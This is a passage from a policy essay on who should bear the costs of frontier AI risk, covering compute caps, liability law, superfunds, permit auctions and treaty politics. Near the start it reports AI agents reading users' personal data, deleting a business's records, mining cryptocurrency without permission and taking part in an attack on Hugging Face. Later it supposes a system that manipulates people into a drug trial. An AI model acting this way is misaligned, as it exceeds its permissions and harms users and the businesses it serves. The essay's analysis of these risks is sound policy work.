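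Other developers have had similar trouble. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In one, a model read a user's personal information, and in another, a model deleted a real business's records. In December 2025, researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba had reported that an agent tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), though most may prove trivial.

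The cause of these harms is much easier to establish than the cause of a flood. About a week after the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI publicly accepted that its agents were involved. But victims can seek money through the courts, and the losses to date are far too small to justify moving a large part of the world's compute from one country to another. The incidents matter more as evidence of what developers know, since no leading developer has been able to call loss of control purely theoretical since July 2026.

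OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that California had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a weaker defence of the conduct, because a common practice can still be careless. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio, although most tugboats didn't have one.

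A count of incidents would be a poor basis for dividing compute. Most known incidents came to light because the companies disclosed them. If each disclosure reduced a company's share, companies would look less hard for incidents and report fewer of those they found.

### What past work adds to a future danger

The World Economic Forum article on carbon markets concedes that "compute is not harm." Some of the carbon dioxide that a power station emitted in 1990 is still in the air and warming the planet, whereas a training run from 2023 is over and its chips are now used for other work. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage whoever emits it, but of two equally large training runs, one may produce a weather model and the other a system that can break into banks.

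A training run leaves behind mainly knowledge. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that language models improve predictably as developers add compute, which gave companies a reason to buy far more of it. Newer methods may replace this knowledge, but anyone can copy it, and natural processes don't slowly remove it as they do carbon dioxide.

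A demonstration can matter as much as a method, because competitors save a great deal of money if somebody else has already shown which expensive idea works. Few companies knew how many people wanted a product like ChatGPT until OpenAI released it in November 2022, which made the demand clear to every large technology company and its investors.

The leaders also put pressure on one another. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and says commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Druzin and colleagues add that competition intensified when DeepSeek and Alibaba released strong models, so the pressure comes from China as well as the United States. Existing models have also begun to help build new ones, which Amodei says is the main reason AI has advanced so much faster since the summer of 2026.

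The harm from the race is perhaps best measured in lost time. Suppose that dangerous systems would have arrived in 2034 without the race and will now arrive in 2031. The racers have then taken away three years that everyone else could have used to prepare. Amodei himself thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, losing that time could greatly increase it.

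The law sometimes holds earlier parties liable for harm that someone else freely chose to cause, so whoever trains a dangerous system in 2031 might not be solely responsible for it. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. A developer that lets thieves copy a dangerous model seems liable for similar reasons, while a researcher who published a useful idea in good faith seems much less so. Starting a race is somewhere between the two, because nobody forced competitors to follow, but it was easy to foresee that they would.

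The companies that train the next generation of systems will mostly be those that trained the last. A charge on new training alone would therefore fall on much the same parties, and nobody would have to argue about who was responsible for work done in 2017. The main difference would be for newcomers. A country that trained its first large model in 2028 would pay as much for that run as the United States paid for an equally large and dangerous one. Only an argument from past contribution would justify giving the newcomer better terms.

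### The defence that someone else would have built it

Developers often say that AI would have arrived without them. Amodei argues that if Anthropic and others had not built it, authoritarian powers might have done so instead. In January 2026 he called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If that is right, the leading developers' work may have made little difference, and it seems strange to hold them liable for a danger the world would have faced anyway.

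The political scientist Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because laws and markets influence how a technology develops. He blames the present danger on a few companies racing for customers and investment. Amodei's own proposals also assume that companies and governments can change the pace of development.

The best Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones, but Chinese developers achieved this after American companies had published methods, demonstrated products and started a race. The gap shows how quickly a competitor can follow a leader, so it doesn't prove that someone else would have built frontier AI without the American companies, or show how long that would have taken.

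Suppose, though, that any single company really was replaceable. For example, suppose any three of four developers could keep the race going at full speed. If one dropped out, the danger would arrive on the same date, but if all four did, it would arrive four years later. A rule that charged each company only for the difference it made alone would charge all four nothing, even though together they brought the danger forward by four years.

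Parfit discusses this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, since the other's bullet would have been fatal anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Similarly, American courts have held both fire-setters liable when two carelessly lit fires merged and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed.

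In these cases, both parties acted. A developer who says that China would have built AI has a worse excuse, because it is pointing to someone who might have acted but didn't need to. Similarly, a burglar must return stolen silver even if another burglar was planning to steal it.

The argument that someone else would have done the same is more persuasive as a justification than as an excuse. A developer may say that it joined the race because a less careful company would otherwise have taken its place. If this is true, its decision reduced the danger, and it is hard to see why it should owe anything for that. But the claim needs evidence, since every developer has reason to make it and at most one of them can be the most careful. A new company may also add to the race instead of replacing anyone. Anthropic appears to have done this, since OpenAI and Google carried on after it arrived.

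Even if stopping alone would have been useless, a company could still be at fault for not trying harder to get everyone to stop together. By that standard, the 2026 calls for a slower pace count somewhat in the leaders' favour, though they came after years of racing.

### Credit for safety research and other benefits

Amodei says that Anthropic makes the world safer than it would be without the company, because its published safety methods and the example it sets lower the risk from the whole industry. This is a stronger claim than saying that someone else would have built the technology. He adds that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for safety.

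In principle, a fair account should include the risk that a company's safety research removed. If a company's models added ten units of risk and its research removed four from everyone's models, it should answer for six. If the research removed twelve, the company would be owed credit for two. Its profits would not change this, just as a profitable factory that removed more carbon than it emitted would owe nothing for warming.

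The calculation is much harder in practice because the same research can serve both purposes. In 2017 Amodei and several colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. They presented it as a step towards safer systems. The method later helped make ChatGPT polite and useful enough to sell to millions of people, which helped start the race.

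Companies also can't be trusted to grade their own contributions. Carbon markets have had trouble with questionable offsets, as the World Economic Forum article notes, even though a tonne of carbon is much easier to measure than a unit of AI risk. The article's own proposal avoids some of this problem by rewarding present safety rather than past research. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards, and a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

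To be consistent, a critic who counts a future catastrophe against Anthropic should also count future benefits outside safety, such as cures, in its favour, weighting each by its likelihood. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it does, many of the people it saves will never have bought anything from Anthropic.

But producing a benefit does not normally entitle anyone to endanger people who haven't agreed to it. Saving ten lives on Monday doesn't excuse a surgeon's reckless driving on Tuesday. Customers have also already paid for most of the benefits they receive. The benefits are a stronger defense if they go to the same people who bear the risk and if those people could not have had them more safely. The second condition is harder to meet, because slower development might have delivered most of the same cures a few years later. People would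 die because of the delay, however, and the leaders can fairly raise that in their defense.

### Developers, suppliers, investors and users

Frontier developers did not create the risk by themselves. Nvidia designed most of the chips. Venture capitalists put $366 billion into the industry in California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Academics invented many of the methods, and hundreds of millions of users gave the companies a reason to continue.

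Even the incidents of 2026 had several contributors. Ofonagoro wrote in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) that reports linked cases at the three companies to a single testing contractor. If the contractor made a mistake, it presumably bears some of the blame, but the developers still built the agents and chose how to test them.

If two people push a car off a cliff, each may be fully to blame for the loss, but the car should be paid for only once, so the cost has to be divided. It seems reasonable to give the larger share to those who understood the danger and could have decided differently. This applies first to the developers, whose leaders chose how fast to train and when to release.

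Large investors come next, since the race depended on their money and they had read the same warnings. Chip makers have a better excuse, because most of their customers are not training frontier systems. That excuse is weaker when a chip maker sells a hundred thousand chips to a company that has announced it will use them to train frontier systems. Academics usually had less warning and much less control over how others used their work. Individual users each contributed too little to be worth charging, and developers can pass on the cost to users as a group through their prices.

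Responsibility is harder to assign to companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Meta and DeepSeek did much of their work after others had shown how, so they contributed less to starting the race. But a company can't take back weights it has published, and people may remove the safeguards. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot from an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is fairly clearly answerable, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is too.

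Nuclear law avoids most of these arguments by making the operator of a power station liable for an accident even when a supplier was partly at fault. Tran mentions this approach, called liability channelling, among those states might adapt to AI. The developer would pay first and could then try to recover money from its contractors and suppliers. The rule is rough, but it gives victims one party to pursue and gives that party a reason to choose its suppliers carefully.

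### When a state answers for its companies

A treaty would probably give shares to states, so the argument has to show why the United States should answer for what OpenAI did. International law does not usually hold a state responsible for what its companies do. Under the rules the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state answers for private conduct if it directs or controls that conduct. Neither the American nor the Chinese government designed ChatGPT or DeepSeek's models, although both have encouraged their AI industries and subsidised chipmaking. A government that gives subsidies contributes to the risk, but much less than it would by ordering companies to build the models.

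A state can also be at fault for failing to restrain a company. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and trees across the American border. Only Canada could regulate the smelter, just as only the United States can regulate OpenAI. Australia can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, even if agents from that laboratory have read Australian government data.

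Druzin and colleagues think this duty already covers extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it would oblige states to regulate AI now. Lawyers disagree about how far the principle reaches, and no court has applied it to frontier AI in this way.

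Whatever the law requires, governments had enough warning to act. Britain's deputy prime minister spoke of extinction from AI at the United Nations in September 2023. The following month President Biden issued an order on AI that dealt mainly with lesser dangers such as fraud, and President Trump later revoked it. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. In 2026 California was suing OpenAI, while investment in AI companies was helping to turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The case against these governments is that they knew of the danger, had the power to reduce it and left that work largely to the companies.

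This case does not apply equally to every rich country. Britain and France have AI companies and regulate them, but neither could have stopped the race by itself. The United States came closest to having that power. China could have stopped its own developers, though its leaders could say that restraint would have been pointless while American companies raced ahead. American leaders could say the same about China, and the answer that applies to the four developers also applies to both governments.

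Holding a state liable burdens its citizens, most of whom had no say in how AI was developed. A smaller American share would leave less compute for hospitals in Ohio as well as laboratories in San Francisco. Caney's objection that countries are made up of innocent individuals therefore still has some force, but less than it does for carbon. Today's American voters are mostly the same people who elected the governments that chose not to regulate AI, whereas nobody alive today voted in 1850. Chinese citizens had no such vote, so a rule that held people liable because they could have voted differently would have to exempt them.

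States can reduce the problem by deciding who bears the cut at home. If a treaty cut the American share by a tenth, Congress could take the whole reduction from the leading developers and spare hospitals and universities. The state would then mostly pass the cut on to the developers. It would bear the consequences of its own failure to regulate only to the extent that the cut was too large for the developers to absorb, or that Congress chose to protect them.

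## Should contributors pay in compute or in some other way?

Even if the leading developers and their governments owe something for the risk they created, giving them a smaller share of the compute cap needs a separate justification. A brewery that floods a village owes the villagers money and repairs, not a cut in its own water use.

### Why past training does not use up a future share

In the carbon-budget example, the country that had emitted more got less because its emissions had used up most of a fixed total. Using compute in one year doesn't reduce the amount available in later years. A data centre that ran at full speed in 2024 can perform about as many operations in 2027 as one that stood idle. If states allow the world 1,000 units of compute a year from 2027, all 1,000 are available that year, regardless of who used compute before. Neumayer's formula would still assign the heavy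 user a "debt", but that user's past use would not have left anyone else with less compute.

A limit on the number of chips in the world looks more like a carbon budget, because if country A owns 600 of the 1,000 chips that a treaty permits, only 400 are left for country B. But A's chips still exist, and the treaty could reassign them. Only A's present ownership reduces B's share, so a country that trained very large models in 2024 and then sold its chips would owe nothing on this ground.

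States could create a true budget by capping the total number of operations ever used for frontier training. Past runs would then count against it, though old ones would hardly matter. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, an operation three years ago achieved only a twenty-seventh of what one achieves today. A budget that adjusted for this would count a 10^25 FLOP run from 2023 as less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

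Research comes closer to using up something that others need. Barnett points out that when algorithms improve, states have to lower a training ceiling to keep preventing dangerous training runs. If a discovery in California halves the compute needed for a dangerous system, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP has to fall to 5 × 10^23, even for countries that had no part in the discovery. But if those countries can also use the discovery, they can train an equally capable model with half the compute, so most of their loss disappears. The rest falls on people whose large calculations don't benefit from the new method, and a treaty could exempt those calculations.

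### The lead that a cap would protect

The leaders' past work has given them a lasting lead in models, skilled staff and customers, and a cap could protect that lead. Barnett describes a training ceiling, taken from the MIRI draft, that would let companies keep running existing models. The company with the best model when the treaty takes effect could keep selling it, while the ceiling would stop competitors from training a better one.

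Shue argued that people who gained an advantage by leaving the costs to others should carry extra burdens until the advantage is gone. His argument could apply to frontier AI companies, and it suggests why they might pay in compute. A rich company can pay a fine and stay ahead, but it will find staying ahead harder with fewer chips.

This kind of debt should end when the lead ends. The best Chinese models are only about half a year behind, and under a fixed ceiling the followers would catch up while the leaders stopped advancing. If they caught up within two years, a ten-year cut would need some other justification. The lead might last longer under an aggregate cap, because the leaders would keep most of the compute.

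The leaders could also give up their lead more directly, by offering other countries cheap access to their models or licensing the methods that are safe to share. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be a bad way to do this, because nobody could take them back.

### What a smaller share would achieve

The best practical argument for smaller shares is that they would make it harder for the leaders to break out of the agreement. A state that withdraws can use every chip on its territory to race ahead, so the less compute it has, the more time others have to respond.

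A modest cut, however, would delay a forbidden training run very little. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents. If they could all work together at half speed, they would complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling, in about 23 hours. After a cut of one tenth, they would take about 26. To make the same run last a month, the American stock would have to fall below 400,000, or about 2% of the world's present total. No real training run could use every chip in the country at once, but a cut of one tenth lengthens any run by only a ninth. Inspectors who notice a forbidden run on its first day would probably do far more good.

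The relative size of the shares may matter more. *AI 2040* relies on a form of deterrence in which the United States and China can each destroy the other's compute but would lose their own as a result. A critic of *AI 2040* objects that a country whose economy depends less on AI chips might gain an advantage if everybody lost them, so it might be tempted to start the destruction. More equal shares would reduce that temptation, though economies with equal amounts of compute can still depend on it to different degrees.

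These security arguments don't depend on blame. A country that had acquired 12 million chips without adding to the risk would be just as able to break out, so the case for cutting its share would be just as good. Someone who defends smaller shares on these grounds is not relying on the contributor-pays principle.

If permits are tradable, a smaller share need not reduce a country's compute. Suppose the cap is 1,000 permits and the United States gets 648 instead of 720. If permits cost $1 million each, American companies can buy back the missing 72 for $72 million, so the cut works like a fine. The cut reduces the danger of a breakout only if the treaty forbids them to buy the permits back.

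Permanent cuts could also become much more expensive than negotiators expect. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy in which AI can do all human work. Software is then plentiful, but the physical equipment it needs, mainly computers and robots, is scarce. The share of income that goes to the owners of this equipment gradually rises towards 100%. If the model is right, a country that permanently gives up a tenth of its compute may eventually lose a comparable share of its income. A fixed money payment or a temporary cut avoids this.

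### Who else would bear the cost of a cut

A treaty that took compute from the United States could cancel it, which would lower the world total, or give it to other countries, which would increase the number of states able to build frontier AI. A tenth of the American stock is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Dividing that among ten countries would give each about 120,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in less than ten days at half speed. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so each of the ten could have its own frontier programme.

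Barnett expects coordination to become harder as more countries develop advanced AI, because there are more governments to satisfy. Inspection would also become harder, since most of the world's AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres and each new site needs monitoring. Some governments will refuse to open military sites where they may keep chips. The danger depends on how many chips escape inspection, so a small fraction of a very large stock could be enough for a secret training run.

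One way around this is to transfer the right to use compute but leave the chips where they are. A ministry in Kenya could hold permits for machines in Texas and use the machines over the internet. Barnett recommends remote access in general because it keeps hardware where inspectors can find it. But the host country could cut off access during a dispute, so the permit holder would have to trust the state whose power the treaty was supposed to reduce.

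A cut would also reduce the compute available for safety research, most of which needs access to advanced models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI liability, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers already do too little of this research because everyone benefits from it and they can't charge for most of that benefit. A company that loses a tenth of its compute may well protect its products and cut research that brings in no revenue. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but disbanded the team within a year. A treaty could set compute aside for safety work, but inspectors would then have to decide what counts, and research that begins as safety work can also have commercial uses, as did the training method that made ChatGPT saleable.

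Ordinary users would also pay. If the supply of compute falls and demand stays the same, prices rise for hospitals and students as well as AI laboratories. This objection is weaker than the others because a fine or legal liability also raises prices, as Weil acknowledges. Unlike a fine or liability, though, a shortage lets companies that receive free permits charge the higher price and keep the difference, so a cut meant to make the leaders pay could return part of the money to them.

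### Whether a ceiling already makes the leaders pay

A defender of the leaders may reply that a cap alone would make them pay enough, since even a uniform one would fall mostly on them. The largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters this year (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), expecting AI to keep improving. Much of that hardware would be worth less under a strict cap, even if it could still run existing models. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* likewise expects the much looser cap in *AI 2040* to reduce AI laboratories' profits significantly.

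These losses are real, but they probably do not all count as payment. A haulage company that has to stop overloading its lorries loses profit it should never have made, and that loss does not compensate anyone for the years when its lorries were dangerous. By the same reasoning, a developer does not contribute to the common good by losing the profits it could have earned from training runs too dangerous to allow.

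The case for relief is stronger for hardware, because a company that built a data centre in 2024 broke no law and cannot get the money back. It seems fair to deduct some of that loss from what the company owes, unless it already had good reason to expect a cap when it built. Leading companies should also subtract from their losses whatever they gain when the cap protects their existing models from competition. These losses reduce what the companies owe but don't cancel it.

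### Making developers liable for disasters

The most familiar alternative is to let victims sue. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. Weil thinks this standard would let developers escape liability too often, because the best-known precautions may not be good enough and courts rarely ask whether a company should have built the system at all. He would apply strict liability, under which anyone who does something abnormally dangerous pays for the resulting harm, however careful they were. The law already applies strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

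Strict liability fails where a disaster is too big to pay for. A company that would go bankrupt after killing a million people has no further financial reason to avoid killing ten million, and after human extinction no court would be left to award damages. Weil proposes collecting for such disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In his hypothetical example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay for the larger disaster that the system's behaviour showed to be possible.

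How well this works depends on the number of near misses. Suppose developers can expect 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion disaster. Charging $10 billion for each would cover the expected loss, and a large company could perhaps insure itself for that amount. With only ten near misses per disaster, the charge would have to be $1 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil accepts that his scheme is weak if near misses are rare. According to Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models' capabilities are. An insurer would then have to assess the danger before a company could go ahead.

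The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would impose strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes more than $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If several of these companies contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then claim from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. Companies that publish a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

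The bill applies the contributor-pays principle quite directly, but only to harm that a particular model has caused. The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall below its thresholds. Passive investors, cloud providers, universities and users would owe nothing under it, although large investors knew of the danger and paid for much of the race.

Liability also fails to cover the contribution that matters most here. Weil gives the example of a developer whose publications help competitors catch up, so that the leading laboratories hurry and one of them causes a disaster. He says no court would hold the first developer liable, even though it clearly increased the risk. Starting or speeding up a race is this kind of contribution. A liability law can make future development safer without making anyone compensate for the years already lost to the race.

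Developers can lobby against liability, too. Under a bill introduced in Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a frontier developer would not have to pay for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

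### Making competitors cover the rest

No single company could pay for a large enough disaster, so Ben Gil Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes that other AI companies cover what the responsible company can't. He models this on the guarantee schemes through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer. Each company's contribution would depend on how risky it is, which regulators could estimate from its compute and AI revenue.

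Suppose a developer causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. Three other developers must cover the remaining $300 billion. If regulators assign them 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk, they pay $150 billion, $90 billion and $60 billion. Each would therefore want the others to be careful. Friedman hopes they would watch one another and share safety methods instead of cutting corners to stay ahead.

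The scheme is less fair than strict liability in one respect, because a company may have to pay for a disaster that it did everything possible to prevent. But the leading developers pushed one another to go faster, so it is reasonable to treat some of the danger as their joint work. Friedman's measure of risk would need adjusting to account for this. Compute and revenue reflect a company's current size, and a new company could have a good deal of both without having helped to start the race.

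Even the pooled money may not cover a large disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

### Collecting the money beforehand

Contributors could pay into a fund before anything goes wrong. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) takes its idea from a Vermont law that charges fossil-fuel companies for the state's climate costs in proportion to their emissions. The law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about twenty years. Frazier would similarly charge AI developers for public costs such as recovering from a wave of cyberattacks.

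Frazier's fund would pay for damage, but the same method could pay for precautions. The formula is

payment = cost of the precautions × (the developer's contribution ÷ all developers' contributions).

If the precautions cost $30 billion and a developer is responsible for 40% of the contributions, it pays $12 billion. The full $30 billion would be less than 5% of what the largest American technology companies are spending on compute clusters this year. Unlike a lawsuit, the fund doesn't have to connect a developer to a particular disaster, so it can charge developers for taking part in a race.

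Reducing contributors' compute shares requires a measure of contribution. Frontier training compute is the easiest to count, but it leaves out publications and product launches that drew in competitors. Frazier suggests that apportionment is easier than it looks because there are few leading developers, and he is right that it is easier than for carbon. A panel would still have to decide how many FLOP to assign to the release of ChatGPT, and any particular number would be hard to defend.

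Frazier also warns that companies may challenge such a law for punishing conduct that was legal at the time. American courts have generally upheld one precedent, the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste they dumped before the law existed. Courts are less certain to uphold the climate versions, and the federal government sued Vermont and New York over theirs in 2025. AI companies would no doubt fight a law aimed at them as hard as oil companies fight the climate laws.

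Auctioning permits would raise money without anyone having to investigate the past. In Joel Christoph's proposal for the World Economic Forum, a regulator would cap the compute for high-stakes training runs and sell tradable permits. Safer developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute, so a run of 100 units might require 80 permits for a developer with good safeguards and 150 for a careless one. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than buying permits.

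Sharing permit revenue globally could move very large sums between countries. If 1,000 permits sold for $100 million each and American companies bought 72% of them, those companies would pay $72 billion of the $100 billion raised. If governments then shared the revenue equally per person, the United States would get back about $4 billion, leaving a net outflow of $68 billion. Deducting a tenth of its share for its past contribution would reduce the $4 billion to $3.6 billion, a trivial change compared with that outflow.

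An auction charges companies for the compute they use from now on, so it isn't payment for risk they have already created, even if the leading companies would pay most of it. Developers will also pay almost nothing if the cap exceeds what they want to use. The European Union gave out too many carbon permits at first, and their price collapsed.

Verification is perhaps the most suitable thing for contributors to pay for. A cap needs chips whose location can be proved, methods for telling training from other uses, inspectors and secure data centres. Barnett says that some of the monitoring technology exists only as prototypes that cannot yet withstand attack by a state. Contributors could fund this work in proportion to their share of the risk. American nuclear regulation is a partial precedent, since reactor operators pay most of their regulator's costs through fees.

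Having the leaders in frontier AI pay for inspections would directly reduce the danger without creating new frontier programmes or taking compute from safety researchers. It would also give the leaders confidence that their rivals were complying. The main risk is that whoever pays the inspectors gains influence over them. A treaty should therefore send the money to a common body and give the payers no say in whom it employs or what it inspects. Inspections may also cost much less than is owed, in which case the leaders could pay the rest into a fund for countries that had no part in the race.

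### Whether the leaders would agree

A cap cannot work without the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, or without China, because American leaders are unlikely to stop while their main competitor carries on. Both countries can therefore veto any rule that penalizes them for past AI development.

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), the American law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a climate treaty is possible only if every state believes that joining will leave it better off than it would be without the treaty. They present this as a practical limit, since nobody can force a sovereign state to sign. In their view, rich countries may have strong duties to help poor ones but should meet them outside the climate treaty.

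The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies in *Debating Climate Ethics* (2016), which he wrote with Weisbach, that such a condition rewards those who do the damage. If a country can hurt others without much harm to itself, its victims may have to pay it to stop, which he compares to extortion. A second reply is that states don't always define their interests so narrowly. Britain, for example, spent heavily for decades to suppress the Atlantic slave trade after ending its own part in it.

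Gardiner is right that an agreement can satisfy everyone and still be unjust. But his objection doesn't show that an unwilling state will sign, and a cap won't protect anyone if the United States rejects it.

Posner and Weisbach's condition leaves more room for payment than it seems to. If a safe agreement were worth $500 billion more to the United States than no agreement, the country could pay $100 billion for its past contribution and still be $400 billion better off. The condition only limits how much each state can pay, so fairness can still help decide how much it should pay within that limit. The limit may also be higher for AI than for the climate, because some large emitters expect to suffer less from warming than the countries they harm, whereas extinction would kill everyone, including Americans and Chinese.

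A government will accept this only if it takes the danger seriously, and the country in front may be the slowest to do so. The scenario's reply to the critic mentioned above says that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal than the leader, which would have to accept the smaller share.

The United States will not easily accept the lowest compute cap after recently trying to limit most other countries' compute. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited AI chip exports to most countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the rule a few months later. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the rule was meant to keep the United States the main location for frontier training.

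A president's consent may not be enough either. Ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the compute belongs to private companies that can go to court. The commentator Dave Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States is much less able than China to direct firms quickly. The US government can obtain money more easily than chips, because Congress already taxes companies and uses the revenue to fund agreements with other countries.

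### How the threat of a penalty would change behaviour

States and companies would react to a penalty long before any treaty took effect. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI may stockpile chips first. The rule for dividing compute can reduce or increase this stockpiling.

A deduction from present holdings would do little to stop a rush to buy chips before signing. Suppose each party gets permits for the chips it owns on the day of signing, minus one tenth for its contribution to the risk. A company that buys 1,000 extra chips the week before gains 900 permits, so it has an incentive to buy as many as it can. To remove that incentive, negotiators have to base permits on holdings at a date that has already passed, so that later purchases bring no extra permits.

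If states announce in 2027 that they will count contributions only from 2029 onwards, developers have two years to train as much as they can without adding to what they owe. A start date in the past avoids that rush. But if the count also ends in the past, it gives developers no reason to slow down now, because further training won't affect what they owe. The better rule would count from a past date until the treaty takes effect, so that each new frontier run before then increases what its developer owes.

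That rule also has drawbacks. Each year without a treaty would increase what the leaders owed on signing one, so they might decide to stay out. They would also have reason to train through foreign subsidiaries or underreport their training. States could make staying out less attractive by capping the total, so that a late signatory never owed more than the agreement was worth to it. Reducing evasion would require inspectors who could examine past training records, and the parties with the most to hide would have to give them access.

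## Should those who profited from frontier AI pay instead?

Many people who never trained a model have made money from frontier AI. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, they should help pay for making AI safe, in proportion to what they gained, even if they did nothing to cause the danger. States that adopted this principle could charge Nvidia or a venture capital fund without first working out how much it had contributed to the AI race.

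### Gaining from a wrong

The political theorist Daniel Butt (2014), in *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’*, illustrates the principle with a story about a hedge. A woman hires a gardener to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock, and leaves him £1,000 and a note. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the gardener cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour had meant to order the same peacock at the same price but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted, and has the cash ready for the gardener when the woman knocks at his door.

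Butt thinks there is a strong case for giving her the envelope, though he reports that audiences divide sharply over it. He argues that people are inconsistent if they condemn a wrong but refuse to undo its effects, when undoing those effects would leave them no worse off than if the wrong had never happened. He claims only that some benefits from wrongdoing create a duty, even when the person who benefits is innocent and had no choice.

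Edward Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, applies a similar idea to countries that grew rich from past emissions. According to Heyward (2021), in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, Page distinguished two versions of it in a 2012 article. Under "wrongful enrichment", people must give up a gain only if somebody was to blame for the injustice that produced it. Page prefers "unjust enrichment", which doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Under this version, a country that profited from accidentally using too much of a shared atmosphere must pay until it has given up the whole gain or repaired the harm, whichever comes first, unless paying would cause it great hardship.

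*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* (Barry and Kirby 2017) gives an example that supports the second version. An upstream village catches many fish and stores them in snow, with no way of knowing that the river can run out of fish. It does run out, and the village downstream goes hungry. The upstream villagers did nothing blameworthy, but they should clearly give the downstream village some fish. If they have already given the fish to a neighbouring town, that town should share them.

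Under the wrongful version, Nvidia's shareholders owe something only if AI developers acted wrongly, which the developers deny. The unjust version requires only that the profits came at other people's expense. That seems easier to show, because the companies exposed everyone to a danger that most people never agreed to and weren't compensated for.

### Why the climate reasons mostly don't apply

Climate ethicists turned to the beneficiary-pays principle largely because emitters who had died, or who had not known they were causing harm, left behind wealth that living people can pay from. The principle is hardly needed for frontier AI, since the leading developers still exist and knew of the danger.

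The non-identity problem also nearly disappears because, as Barry and Kirby point out, it arises only across generations. Almost everyone who has made money from frontier AI was alive before the race began, so we can sensibly ask whether the race made them richer.

The case for applying the principle to AI therefore has to rest on how many parties it reaches. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for harm by a single AI agent can be divided among the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Courts could take years to divide the blame, but the parties' profits are often much easier to find because companies publish accounts.

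### Who has gained, and how much

Nvidia is the company that has most clearly profited. It reported a net profit of about $120 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026, compared with $9.8 billion four years earlier. Its profits over the three years to January 2026 totalled about $223 billion. If it would otherwise have earned $9.8 billion a year, the AI boom brought it roughly $193 billion. Not all of that came from frontier AI, since Nvidia also sells chips for games, scientific research and ordinary business software.

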